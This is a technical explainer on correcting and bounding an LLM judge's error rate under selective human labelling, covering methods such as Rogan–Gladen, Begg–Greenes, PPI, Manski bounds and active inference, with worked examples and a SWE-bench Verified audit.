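The Begg–Greenes approach does not always need the labelled set to have the true share of good outputs. In the first example it gives the right answer even though the share among the labels is 46% and the true share is 70%. Lee and colleagues write that Begg–Greenes, PPI and labels alone all have this requirement. For Begg–Greenes, they are correct if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same inside and outside the labelled set, because a difference in the overall share of good outputs then also causes a difference in the share among approved outputs.

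A share of 114% is an obvious warning that Rogan–Gladen is the wrong correction. But 86% looks plausible, so a developer who wrongly used Begg–Greenes would have no reason to doubt it. Rogan–Gladen can also give a wrong answer that looks plausible. It would have given 13% if the doctors had labelled 5% of the approved outputs and 1% of the rejected ones. The four counts and the approval rate usually fit equally well whether labelling followed the proxy's verdict or the truth, so the developer has to know how people or software chose which outputs to label.

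If software chose which outputs to label and recorded its rule, it is easy to see when the choice depended on the judge's verdict. It is harder to be sure that the choice depended only on whether the outputs were actually good. For example, reviewers might pick out bad outputs that look wrong at a glance. The judge probably rejects most of those too, so its specificity will look too high on the labelled outputs, and Rogan–Gladen will overestimate the share of good outputs.

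### Precision when labels are random

If the labels are a random sample, both corrections approach the right answer, but they differ in precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large samples no standard method is more precise than averaging P(good | verdict) over all outputs, which is the Begg–Greenes calculation. For pass-or-fail grades, PPI++ with the best λ is equally precise. Original PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is worse still unless the judge is perfect.

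For the judge in the example, 400 random labels alone give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts reduces this to 1.8 points with Begg–Greenes but raises it to 3.0 with Rogan–Gladen. The increase occurs because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which magnifies the sampling noise in the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 human choices each, treated a random 10% of the choices as labelled, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ and the Begg–Greenes approach were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100.

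Lee and colleagues compared the precision of Rogan–Gladen with that of simply averaging the same number of human labels, assuming an unlimited supply of verdicts. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan–Gladen is more precise only if both are above about 85% and the share of good outputs is not too close to 0% or 100%. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved the model Alpaca-13B, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. With random labels, there is little reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen. Its advantage is that it can still work when the labelled set has the wrong share of good outputs.

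### How robust is Rogan–Gladen?

Lee and colleagues demonstrated this advantage in a simulation. They simulated a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the example above grading 1,000 outputs, half of them good, and varied the share of good outputs among 200 labelled ones from 25% to 75%. Over 10,000 repeats, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed close to the true 50%, while the other methods' estimates moved further from it as the labelled set became less balanced. With a labelled set that is 75% good, the simulation's settings imply an estimate of about 60% from PPI and 66% from Begg–Greenes.

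*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the same claim against its own method, which converts judge scores into predicted gold labels. When 30% or 70% of the labelled outputs were good, instead of about 51%, that method's estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's bias averaged less than one point.

In both tests, only the share of good outputs changed. The simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets by construction, so the simulation could not show whether this holds for real judges.

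Lee and colleagues' test with real human choices doesn't settle the question either. They estimated how often people preferred each of six models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human choices as labels. Over 100 random splits, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But random splits make the labelled and unlabelled sets alike, so this test shows only that the method works when labels are chosen at random.

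Correcting the scores could also make the rankings less accurate. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its raw verdicts ranked the six models exactly as people did in 86% of splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With 40% of the choices labelled, the correction instead raised the figure from 61% to 75%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when a developer measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and reuses those rates for another model. The two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right one.

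In biology, the judge Mistral Large approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 77%, but Rogan–Gladen estimated it at 24% using the rates measured on Qwen. Gemma was 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected scores made it look 33 points less accurate (95% interval: 19 to 49 points). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 5.

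Fiedler derives a formula for this bias. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, let Se and Sp be the sensitivity and specificity on the outputs of interest, and let Se′ and Sp′ be the same rates on the labelled set. Then

estimate − θ = [θ × (Se − Se′) − (1 − θ) × (Sp − Sp′)] / (Se′ + Sp′ − 1).

For Gemma in biology, this gives about −46 points, which explains most of the 52-point error. The rest is probably sampling noise.

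Developers can compare J between the two models, but finding no clear difference isn't enough to justify sharing the rates. In mathematics, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

Medical researchers have long known that a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains how this happens when a disease is defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. If the whole population becomes healthier, fewer people have the disease, and those who do tend to be closer to the cutoff. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises. In one of the paper's scenarios, both vary by about 30%.

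The same thing can happen to a judge. Suppose "good" means a doctor's score of 6 or more. A better model writes more good answers, and they score further above 6, so the judge recognises them more easily. Its bad answers are closer to 6, so the judge more often mistakes them for good ones. Rogan–Gladen is needed because the share of good outputs changes, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed, and a better model can change both.

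The two errors also add up, because sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. If the labelled set in the example had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen would estimate that 58% of outputs are good instead of 70%.

Judges that give scores instead of verdicts may have a similar problem. In an exploratory analysis of two collections of student essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) cautions against using the harshness measured in one setting to correct a judge's scores in another.

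### When difficulty affects both the errors and the labels

Both corrections can fail even if reviewers choose which outputs to label without using the verdict or the truth. Suppose half of the 10,000 outputs are easy to grade and half are hard. The judge approves 90% of the good outputs in both halves, but it rejects 90% of the bad outputs in the easy half and only 60% in the hard half. Reviewers label a random 20% of the easy outputs and 2% of the hard ones.

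| | Good, approved | Good, rejected | Bad, approved | Bad, rejected | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 easy | 3,600 | 400 | 100 | 900 | 20% |
| 5,000 hard | 2,700 | 300 | 800 | 1,200 | 2% |

As before, 70% of outputs are good and the judge's error rate is 16%. But approved outputs in the easy half are more likely both to be good and to have a label. Labelled approved outputs are therefore better than approved outputs in general, and Begg–Greenes puts the share of good outputs at 77%. Bad outputs in the easy half are more likely both to be rejected and to have a label, so the judge's specificity appears to be 85% instead of 70%, and Rogan–Gladen puts the share of good outputs at 76%.

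Averaging the labels alone gives 78%, and PPI with λ = 1 gives 77%. The four methods give similar estimates, but all are wrong. The two corrections also estimate the judge's error rate at about 11% instead of 16%, and its mean error at −4 or −5 points instead of +2. A developer who trusted them would conclude that the judge is too strict when it is too lenient.

If the developer recorded the difficulty of every output, they can solve this by applying the correction separately to the easy and hard halves. Begg–Greenes and Rogan–Gladen then both estimate that 80% of easy outputs and 60% of hard ones are good, which average to 70%. In this example, the labels alone would also be enough, because reviewers chose outputs at random within each half.

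The corrections are needed when the selection of outputs to label is also skewed within each half. If reviewers label more of the rejected outputs in each half, the developer should use Begg–Greenes within each half. If the labelled set has the wrong share of good outputs but the judge's sensitivity and specificity are stable at each level of difficulty, the developer should use Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues suggest a version of this for response length. The developer measures sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long responses, corrects each group, and combines the results.

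Correcting within groups makes the estimate less precise because some groups have few labels. In the example, the hard half has 100 labels, and J there is only 0.5. The standard error of the overall share is about 2.1 points with Begg–Greenes and 3.9 with Rogan–Gladen.

Grouping cases by many recorded features may produce more groups than there are labels. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) describes two alternatives for labels that are missing at random. One is outcome modelling, which predicts the true label from the recorded features, including the proxy's verdict. The other uses each case's features to estimate its chance of being labelled, then groups cases with similar chances.

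The groups also have to separate the outputs the judge grades well from those it grades badly, and broad categories such as topic may not do this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checked answers against 130 checklist lines, each specific to one question. Five of the lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A labelled set that happened to omit those five lines would miss 29% of the errors, and grouping the remaining labels by topic or length wouldn't recover them.

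## What can be concluded when labelling depends on the error itself?

Every correction so far requires some knowledge of how outputs were chosen for labelling, which developers often lack. Reviewers skip answers that confuse them or investigate ones that caused trouble, and nobody records why. The labels are then missing not at random, and on their own they put bounds on the error rate but can't determine it. A developer willing to make further assumptions can narrow the bounds, or sometimes obtain a single estimate.

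### Two populations with the same data

Suppose 10,000 answers have the same topic, length and judge's score, so nothing on record distinguishes them. Doctors label 400 and find the judge wrong on 40. Either of the populations below would produce those labels.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong, labelled | 40 | 40 |
| Judge right, labelled | 360 | 360 |
| Judge wrong, unlabelled | 960 | 2,960 |
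| Judge right, unlabelled | 8,640 | 6,640 |
| True error rate | 10% | 30% |

In population A, the doctors label 4% of the answers whether the judge was right or wrong. In population B, they label 5.1% of the answers the judge got right but only 1.3% of those it got wrong, perhaps because those are harder to follow. In both cases, the developer sees 40 errors, 360 correct verdicts and 9,600 unlabelled answers. A larger audit of the same kind wouldn't help, because the counts from the two populations would still match. Statisticians say that the error rate is *not identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would fit more than one value.

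Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give the general form of the problem. Let α₁ be the share of all outputs that are both wrong and labelled, and let ρ₁ be the chance that a wrong output gets a label. Define α₀ and ρ₀ in the same way for outputs that the judge got right. The error rate is α₁/ρ₁. The labels reveal α₁, which is 0.4% here, but not ρ₁. The only constraint is that the two kinds of output make up the whole population:

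α₁/ρ₁ + α₀/ρ₀ = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the error rate could be anything from 0.4%, if the doctors labelled every wrong answer, to 96.4%, if they labelled every right one.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem by itself. Dawid and Skene's well-known method infers the truth from how often several raters agree, but it assumes that their errors are independent given the truth. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without this assumption, the verdicts of several language models determine only a range for the share of good outputs. Outside evidence about a judge's accuracy can narrow the range. For example, the judge from the previous section approved 72% of outputs. If separate tests put its sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.6 and 0.8, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a share of good outputs between 58% and 80%.

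### Worst-case bounds on a real audit

The economist Charles Manski showed how to set limits on the proxy's error without knowing how labelling depends on it. The analyst fills in every missing label in the most favourable way, then in the least favourable way, and reports both results. These are the narrowest limits the data can support without further assumptions.

We can try this on a recent audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model writes a fix for each bug, and unit tests serve as the proxy for whether the fix works, but they can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

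The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82 problems. In 49 (35.5%), the tests were too narrow. One test, for example, imported a function not named in the problem description, so many correct fixes failed. Another 26 (18.8%) had tests that checked for things outside the description, and 7 (5.1%) had other faults. OpenAI also writes "at least 59.4%", so 82 may be an undercount, but we take it as exact here.

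Nobody audited the other 362 problems. If all of them are sound, 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. If all of them are faulty, the total is 444 (88.8%). The audit alone can't narrow this range. There is no sampling noise, because the 500 problems are the whole population.

(Strictly speaking, positivity fails here. OpenAI chose problems by o3's results, which it has on record, and a problem that o3 solved consistently had no chance of an audit. The bounds are the same as they would be if the engineers had chosen problems for reasons that nobody recorded.)

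This range is wide, but it excludes an earlier estimate of the benchmark's error rate. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions an estimate that 5–10% of the problems contain errors. That would be 25 to 50 problems, but OpenAI's engineers found 82 in little more than a quarter of the set. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems, but even if all 16 it leaves out were among the 82, at least 13.6% of the rest would be faulty. The two organisations may have counted different things as errors.

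Worst-case bounds can also be computed for the mean error. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, the 400 labelled answers have a mean error of 0.9, and the judge's scores average 7.2 on the 9,600 unlabelled answers. The mean error over all answers then lies between −2.7, if the doctors would have given every unlabelled answer a 10, and +6.9, if they would have given every one a 0. For an exponential average such as M(t), the upper bound depends almost entirely on the largest error the scale allows.

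The bounds on the difference between two judges' error rates can be much narrower, because outputs on which the judges agree don't affect that difference. In the telecom audit described earlier, people labelled every query on which Qwen and Opus disagreed. Qwen made 18 fewer errors than Opus across all 382 queries, so its error rate was 4.7 percentage points lower, whatever the correct labels are for the 286 queries on which they agreed.

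Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a similar result about algorithms that guide decisions such as bail. With no assumption about who was released, the data can sometimes show that a better algorithm exists, meaning one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

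### Limiting how much unlabelled outputs can differ

Few people would believe that all 362 unaudited problems are faulty. *Sensitivity analysis* expresses such beliefs as a limit on how far the unlabelled outputs can differ from the labelled ones, then works out what that limit implies for the error estimate.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set out a general framework for this. Among outputs with record x, let μ₁(x) be the error rate on labelled outputs, and let δ(x) be the error rate on unlabelled outputs minus μ₁(x). The true error rate for that record is

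μ₁(x) + (1 − ρ(x)) × δ(x).

The analyst can estimate everything here except δ(x) from the data, and must set lower and upper limits for δ(x). Setting both limits to zero means assuming that labels are missing at random. Allowing every possible value gives Manski's bounds. Most useful analyses lie between these extremes.

One way to state the limits is in terms of Γ, the error rate among unlabelled items divided by the rate among labelled items. In SWE-bench Verified, the problems that the audit found faulty make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and applying the audited fault rate to the unaudited problems would add 43.0 points. The total share of faulty problems is therefore 16.4% + Γ × 43.0%.

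| How often unaudited problems are faulty, at most | Upper bound on the faulty share |
|---|---|
| Never | 16.4% |
| A quarter as often as audited ones | 27.2% |
| Half as often | 37.9% |
| Equally often | 59.4% |
| Always | 88.8% |

The lower bound is 16.4% in every row, since the unaudited problems might all be sound.

The same approach helps in the earlier example, where reviewers skipped the most confused hard outputs and weighting gave an error rate of 3.6% when the true rate was 7.6%. If the developer assumes that unlabelled outputs are wrong between a third as often and three times as often as labelled outputs of the same difficulty, the error rate is between 1.4% and 10.1%, before allowing for sampling noise. This range is much wider than the confidence interval around 3.6%, but it includes the true rate.

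Analysts can instead assume a limit on how strongly the error affected which outputs were labelled. In the audit with 40 errors in 400 labels, the odds of an error among labelled answers are 1 to 9. If a wrong answer was between half and twice as likely to be labelled as a right one, the true error rate is between 5.3% and 18.2%. Population B falls outside this range because its wrong answers were only about a quarter as likely to be labelled as right ones. Rambachan and colleagues prefer limits on the outcomes, because it is hard to reason about what influenced a past decision-maker. They also show how to convert limits on selection into limits on δ(x).

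It often helps to work backwards from a conclusion to its *breakdown point*, where it fails. The claim that fewer than a quarter of SWE-bench Verified problems are faulty fails once 12% of the unaudited problems are faulty, a fifth of the audited rate. The claim that most problems are sound holds until the unaudited rate reaches 46%. Rambachan and colleagues apply this method to loan applications to an Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences found a credit score more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones. They calculated how large those differences would have to be to close the gap, so readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

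### Defending a limit

The data can't confirm a limit, so a developer has to argue for it. o3 consistently solved the unaudited problems, which supports "half as often" because it could hardly have done so if their tests rejected most correct fixes. But a model may also pass a faulty test by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the audit had judged almost impossible, and in one case it recalled in its reasoning an option that the tests required but the description didn't specify.

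The argument also applies only to tests that are too strict. A test that accepts bad fixes makes a problem easier, so choosing problems that o3 failed would tend to miss such tests. Earlier screening offers little reassurance, because three experts reviewed every problem before it entered the benchmark and at least 82 faulty ones still got through. Somebody with OpenAI's full records could look for better evidence by checking whether faults become rarer among the 138 audited problems as o3's success rate rises. A steep decline would support a low limit, but only if it continued beyond the audited range.

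A second measurement, available for every output, can also justify a limit on the error rate among unlabelled outputs. Suppose software flags outputs that the judge probably got wrong, and it classifies 90% of the labelled outputs correctly, counting both flagged and unflagged ones. It flags 6% of the unlabelled outputs. If it also classifies 90% of the unlabelled outputs correctly, between 4% and 16% of them are errors. The lower figure applies if every flag is a false alarm and the software missed errors in another 4% of the outputs. The upper figure applies if every flag is right and the software missed errors in another 10%. Rambachan and colleagues call these *proxy outcome bounds*. They assume that the software is equally accurate on labelled and unlabelled outputs, which is doubtful if reviewers avoided outputs that also confuse the software.

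Expert estimates are another possible source. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who had cardiac arrests. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors withdrew life support or another condition killed them first. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and chose one of seven ranges for the chance of recovery. The researchers treat these answers as imperfect evidence and report them separately from known outcomes. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well sometimes gave very different estimates for the others, so a good fit to the labelled cases is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest.

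A developer could similarly ask doctors for a rough range on answers that nobody has time to grade fully. But if the doctors can grade even a small random sample of those answers, their grades are better evidence than any such estimate.

### Reviewers who check different amounts

When reviewers differ in which outputs they label, the labels from some can provide information about outputs that others leave unlabelled. The 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that named the selective labels problem used this idea in *contraction*, a method for comparing an algorithm with bail judges. Contraction starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because this group provides the most observed outcomes. It then removes the defendants the algorithm ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares how many of the remaining defendants violate their bail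 conditions with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. Rambachan and colleagues point out that this method gives a single value when the data allow a range.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025) analyse the idea in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* using *instrumental variables*, a method from economics that uses a random influence on a choice. Here the random influence is which reviewer gets an output. Reviewers must differ in how much they label, and outputs must be assigned to them at random, at least among outputs with the same record. The reviewer must also affect only whether an output gets a label, not which label it gets. That last condition is easier to accept for bail, where the outcome is a later event, than for doctors' scores, because a doctor who checks more answers may also grade them more strictly.

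Suppose two doctors each receive 5,000 similar answers at random. The first labels 80% of hers and finds errors in 11% of the 5,000. The second labels 40% of his and finds errors in 5% of the 5,000. The first doctor's labels place the error rate between 11% and 31%, and the second's place it between 5% and 65%. Because the two sets are alike, the developer can keep the higher of the lower bounds and the lower of the upper bounds, which gives 11% to 31%. The second doctor's labels don't narrow the range here, but they would have raised the lower bound if he had found errors in more than 11% of his 5,000 answers.

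A single figure requires a further assumption. The first doctor labels 40 percentage points more of her answers than the second and finds 6 percentage points more errors. If the extra answers she labels are typical of all answers, the error rate is 6/40, or 15%. More exactly, the gap between the doctors' chances of labelling an answer must be unrelated to the chance that the judge got it wrong. If the extra answers she labels are mainly suspicious ones, 15% is too high.

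Chen, Li and Mao give three situations in which this assumption holds. In the first, the records contain everything useful for predicting the truth. In the second, the hidden reasons for labelling are independent of the hidden causes of error. Labels are missing at random in both cases, so ordinary weighting would work. The third is more useful because it allows hidden factors to affect both labelling and error. However, those factors must change every reviewer's chance of labelling by exactly the same amount. If a confusing answer is 30 percentage points less likely to be labelled by one doctor, it must be 30 points less likely to be labelled by every other doctor, including one who rarely labels anything.

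Other researchers extrapolate from the actual reviewers to a hypothetical one who labels everything. A straight line through the two doctors' results gives an error rate of 14% for that reviewer. The same labels therefore give 15% or 14%, depending on an assumption that cannot be tested with either doctor's records.

The single figure is also imprecise when reviewers label similar amounts, because the formula divides by the difference between those amounts. Chen, Li and Mao saw a possible sign of this in an experiment with 10,459 home loans whose repayment records were complete. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of loans the officers rejected, and trained classifiers on the rest. Classifiers trained with the bounds were more accurate than those trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held. The researchers suspect that the ratio in the formula was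 hard to estimate.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a different solution in 1979, which models the labelling and the outcome together. In the terms used here, each output has a hidden tendency to be labelled, and this tendency may be correlated with its error. Heckman's model assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution. It follows that

measured mean error = true mean error + c × φ(a)/ρ,

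where ρ is the labelling probability, a is the point on the standard normal curve with a share ρ of the area below it, φ(a) is the height of the curve there, and c measures how strongly labelling and error are related.

Suppose doctors label half of the answers on quiet days and 4% on busy days, when they concentrate on the most alarming ones. The mean error on labelled answers is 0.55 points on quiet days and 0.9 on busy ones. The ratio φ(a)/ρ is about 0.80 at a labelling rate of 50% and 2.15 at 4%. Solving the two equations, one for each type of day, gives c as about 0.26 and the true mean error as about 0.34.

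This calculation needs something that changes the labelling rate but not the errors, which here is the doctors' workload. If the answers on busy days were also harder, the comparison would mix the two effects. Without such a variable, separating them depends entirely on the exact shape of the normal curve. Even with one, there are no data between labelling rates of 50% and 100%, so the result over that range depends on the shape of the curve. A judge that is usually accurate but occasionally off by eight points doesn't have normally distributed errors. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong warn that models of this kind may be misspecified, and look for bounds instead.

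### Variables related to the truth but not to labelling

Their alternative uses a *shadow variable*, which is recorded for every output, related to the truth, and unrelated to labelling once the truth and the other recorded features are known. In their main example, whether customers leave a rating depends on how satisfied they are, but they never see the score that a language model later gives to the customer service transcript. That score can be a shadow variable even if it is often wrong.

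In an audit, the judge's own verdict can play this role if reviewers respond only to the truth. The previous section had an example in which 20% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones were labelled. The judge approved 7,200 outputs, of which 1,260 were labelled good and 45 were labelled bad. It rejected 2,800, of which 140 were labelled good and 105 were labelled bad. Therefore

1,260/ρ(good) + 45/ρ(bad) = 7,200 and 140/ρ(good) + 105/ρ(bad) = 2,800.

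The solution is ρ(good) = 0.20 and ρ(bad) = 0.05, so the developer can recover the labelling probabilities without having recorded them. Each good label then counts 5 times and each bad one 20 times. The judge's errors come to 140 × 5 + 45 × 20 = 1,600 in 10,000, which is the correct rate of 16%. The Rogan–Gladen correction is the same calculation in a different form.

Two unknowns need two different equations. A judge that approved good and bad outputs equally often would supply the same equation twice. A pass-or-fail verdict gives only two equations, too few to determine the labelling probabilities for five possible ratings. Statisticians call the requirement for enough different equations *completeness*. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong drop this requirement and call a variable that need not meet it a *weak* shadow variable. They find the range between the lowest and highest averages that satisfy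 the available equations. In tests on real customer-service conversations with partly simulated data, these ranges were about 89% narrower with the language model's scores than without them. Their midpoints were about 41% closer to the truth than estimates from older methods.

Once the researchers knew the actual rating, the scores added little or nothing to predictions of who left a rating, which supports the assumption. Developers usually can't run this check because it requires the true ratings of people who never gave one. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method fails if reviewers choose what to label based on the judge's verdict or on superficial features that also affect that verdict.

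### Learning from verified good outputs

In some audits every label is positive, because reviewers confirm good outputs and ignore the rest. If doctors have confirmed 400 of 10,000 answers as good, the share of good answers could be anything from 4% to 100%. Computer scientists call learning from such labels *positive-unlabelled* learning. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes the common assumption that a good item's chance of being labelled depends only on its recorded attributes. Even then, the developer has to know that chance to estimate the share. The same 400 labels could come from 8,000 good answers if the doctors confirm 5% of them, or from 4,000 if they confirm 10%.

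Zhang and colleagues proposed PUAudit in 2026 for human reviewers who favour fluent outputs. It applies positive-unlabelled learning to an LLM judge that compares pairs of responses, where people have stated their preference for only some of the pairs. For each pair, PUAudit takes a reward model's internal numerical representation of each response and calculates the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. It then matches the directions from unlabelled pairs with those from human choices, leaving a set fraction unmatched, and reverses the judge's verdict on pairs that match poorly.

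The theory behind PUAudit assumes that all human-preferred improvements point in roughly the same direction and that the judge's mistakes point in a clearly different one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification because quality has many dimensions. For instance, long and short answers may be better for different reasons.

They tested the method on public collections of human preferences. With Mistral 7B as the judge, agreement with people rose on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 points. With Qwen2.5 7B, it rose on four types, by 1.5 to 7 points, and fell slightly on two. With Llemma 7B, it rose by about 3 points on two types but fell from 64% to 52% on another, which had only 172 pairs. Mistral's largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, but reversing every original verdict would have brought agreement to about 62%, since each pair has only two possible winners.

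These results suggest that PUAudit can repair some verdicts, especially those of a weak judge, but it can't certify an error rate. The user has to set the fraction of unlabelled pairs to match, which should be no larger than the share the judge got right. Zhang and colleagues estimate that share from the judge's agreement with people on held-out labelled pairs, which assumes that the judge is about as accurate on unlabelled pairs as on labelled ones. That assumption may fail when labelling is selective, and the experiments don't test it because the researchers divided the human-labelled pairs at random. They could measure the improvement only because they had human preferences for the pairs they treated as unlabelled.

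## How should new gold labels be placed to find suspected errors?

A developer who can pay for new labels can have experts check some of the unlabelled outputs instead of assuming how they differ from the labelled ones. Sending experts the outputs that the judge seems most likely to have misgraded is a good way to find failures, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

In the easy-and-hard population, the judge is wrong on 2% of the 8,000 easy outputs and 30% of the 2,000 hard ones, or 7.6% overall. If experts label 400 hard outputs, they find about 120 errors, compared with about 30 in a random sample of 400. The extra examples are useful to anyone rewriting the judge's prompt. But labels on hard outputs give no information about the easy ones, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 86%.

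Targeted labels can help both find errors and estimate proxy error if the developer gives suspicious outputs a higher chance of being labeled and every output a chance above zero. The developer sets and records this probability, ρ, for each output before the experts start. Software then draws a random number for each output to decide whether it goes to the experts. Labels chosen this way are missing at random and satisfy positivity by construction, so inverse probability weighting can correct for the targeting. A doctor who notices a bad answer outside the draw should report it, but that label stays out of the estimate because nobody knows how likely the doctor was to notice it.

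### Where a label improves the estimate most

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to choose these probabilities so that a fixed number of labels gives the most precise estimate. They call the method *active inference*. It starts with a model that predicts the missing values. In an audit of a judge, g(x) predicts h(e), the function of the error that the developer wants to average, and the estimate is

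(1/N) × Σ { g(xᵢ) + (Lᵢ/ρ(xᵢ)) × (h(eᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) }.

This is the doubly robust estimator with known labelling probabilities, so it is unbiased however poor the predictions are. If ρ is the same for every output, it is the original PPI. Its variance is

(1/N) × { σ²(h) + E[(1/ρ(x) − 1) × (h(e) − g(x))²] }.

Let s²(x) be the average of (h(e) − g(x))² among outputs with record x, so s(x) is the typical size of the predictor's miss. The labelling probabilities ρ(x) affect the variance only through E[s²(x)/ρ(x)]. The developer wants to minimize this term while keeping the expected number of labels at n.

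Raising ρ(x) slightly reduces s²/ρ at a rate of s²/ρ². If that rate were higher for one output than for another, the developer could reduce the variance, at no extra cost, by moving some probability to the output with the higher rate. At the best allocation the rate must therefore be the same everywhere, which means that s/ρ is constant. The best rule is

ρ(x) = (n/N) × s(x)/E[s(x)], where s(x) = √E[(h(e) − g(x))² | x],

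as long as no probability comes out above 1. Survey statisticians know the version for separate groups as Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper.

The rule favours outputs whose error is hard to predict, which are not always the outputs most likely to contain an error. If the judge is always wrong on some kind of output and the predictor has learned this, g is already 1 for those outputs and labelling them adds nothing to the estimate, even though a developer searching for failures would want to find them.

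For pass-or-fail grades, suppose g is the error rate in each group. Then s is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 for easy outputs and √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46 for hard ones, so each hard output should be about 3.3 times as likely to get a label as each easy one. With 400 labels, about 220 would go to easy outputs and 180 to hard ones. The table compares this split with others.

| How the developer places 400 labels | Easy | Hard | Errors found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
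|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 320 | about 80 | 30 | 1.33 |
| Random within groups, in proportion to group size | 320 | 80 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Best split | 220 | 180 | 58 | 1.02 |
| In proportion to each output's chance of error | 84 | 316 | 96 | 1.33 |
| Hard outputs only | 0 | 400 | 120 | No estimate |

A simple random sample would need about 680 labels to match the best split, and would find fewer errors (about 52).

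A developer can easily overdo the targeting, as the fourth row shows. For pass-or-fail predictions, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability. This makes each hard output 15 times as likely to get a label as each easy one, and the estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample. When the predicted error rates are correct and all below 50%, labelling in proportion to them always gives the same standard error as simple random sampling. The rule in the fourth row does find three times as many errors, so a developer who mainly wants examples may still prefer it. Zrnic and Candès recommend blending their rule with uniform probabilities. An equal blend splits the labels into 202 easy and 198 hard, and the standard error falls back to 1.02.

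### How many labels this saves

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on fully labeled datasets. They hid the labels and revealed only those each method selected. The table shows how many fewer labels active inference needed for a confidence interval of the same width.

| Target | Labels saved compared with random labels alone | Labels saved compared with PPI on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
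| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in census data | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

The savings in the middle column come partly from having a good predictor. The last column shows the saving from label placement alone, where 25% means that 300 well-placed labels give as precise an estimate as 400 random ones. This saving is larger in the census data, probably because the model's income predictions are much less accurate for some people than for others. None of the quantities estimated here is a proxy's error. In an audit of a judge, the saving depends on how well the developer can identify the cases where the judge's errors are hard to predict.

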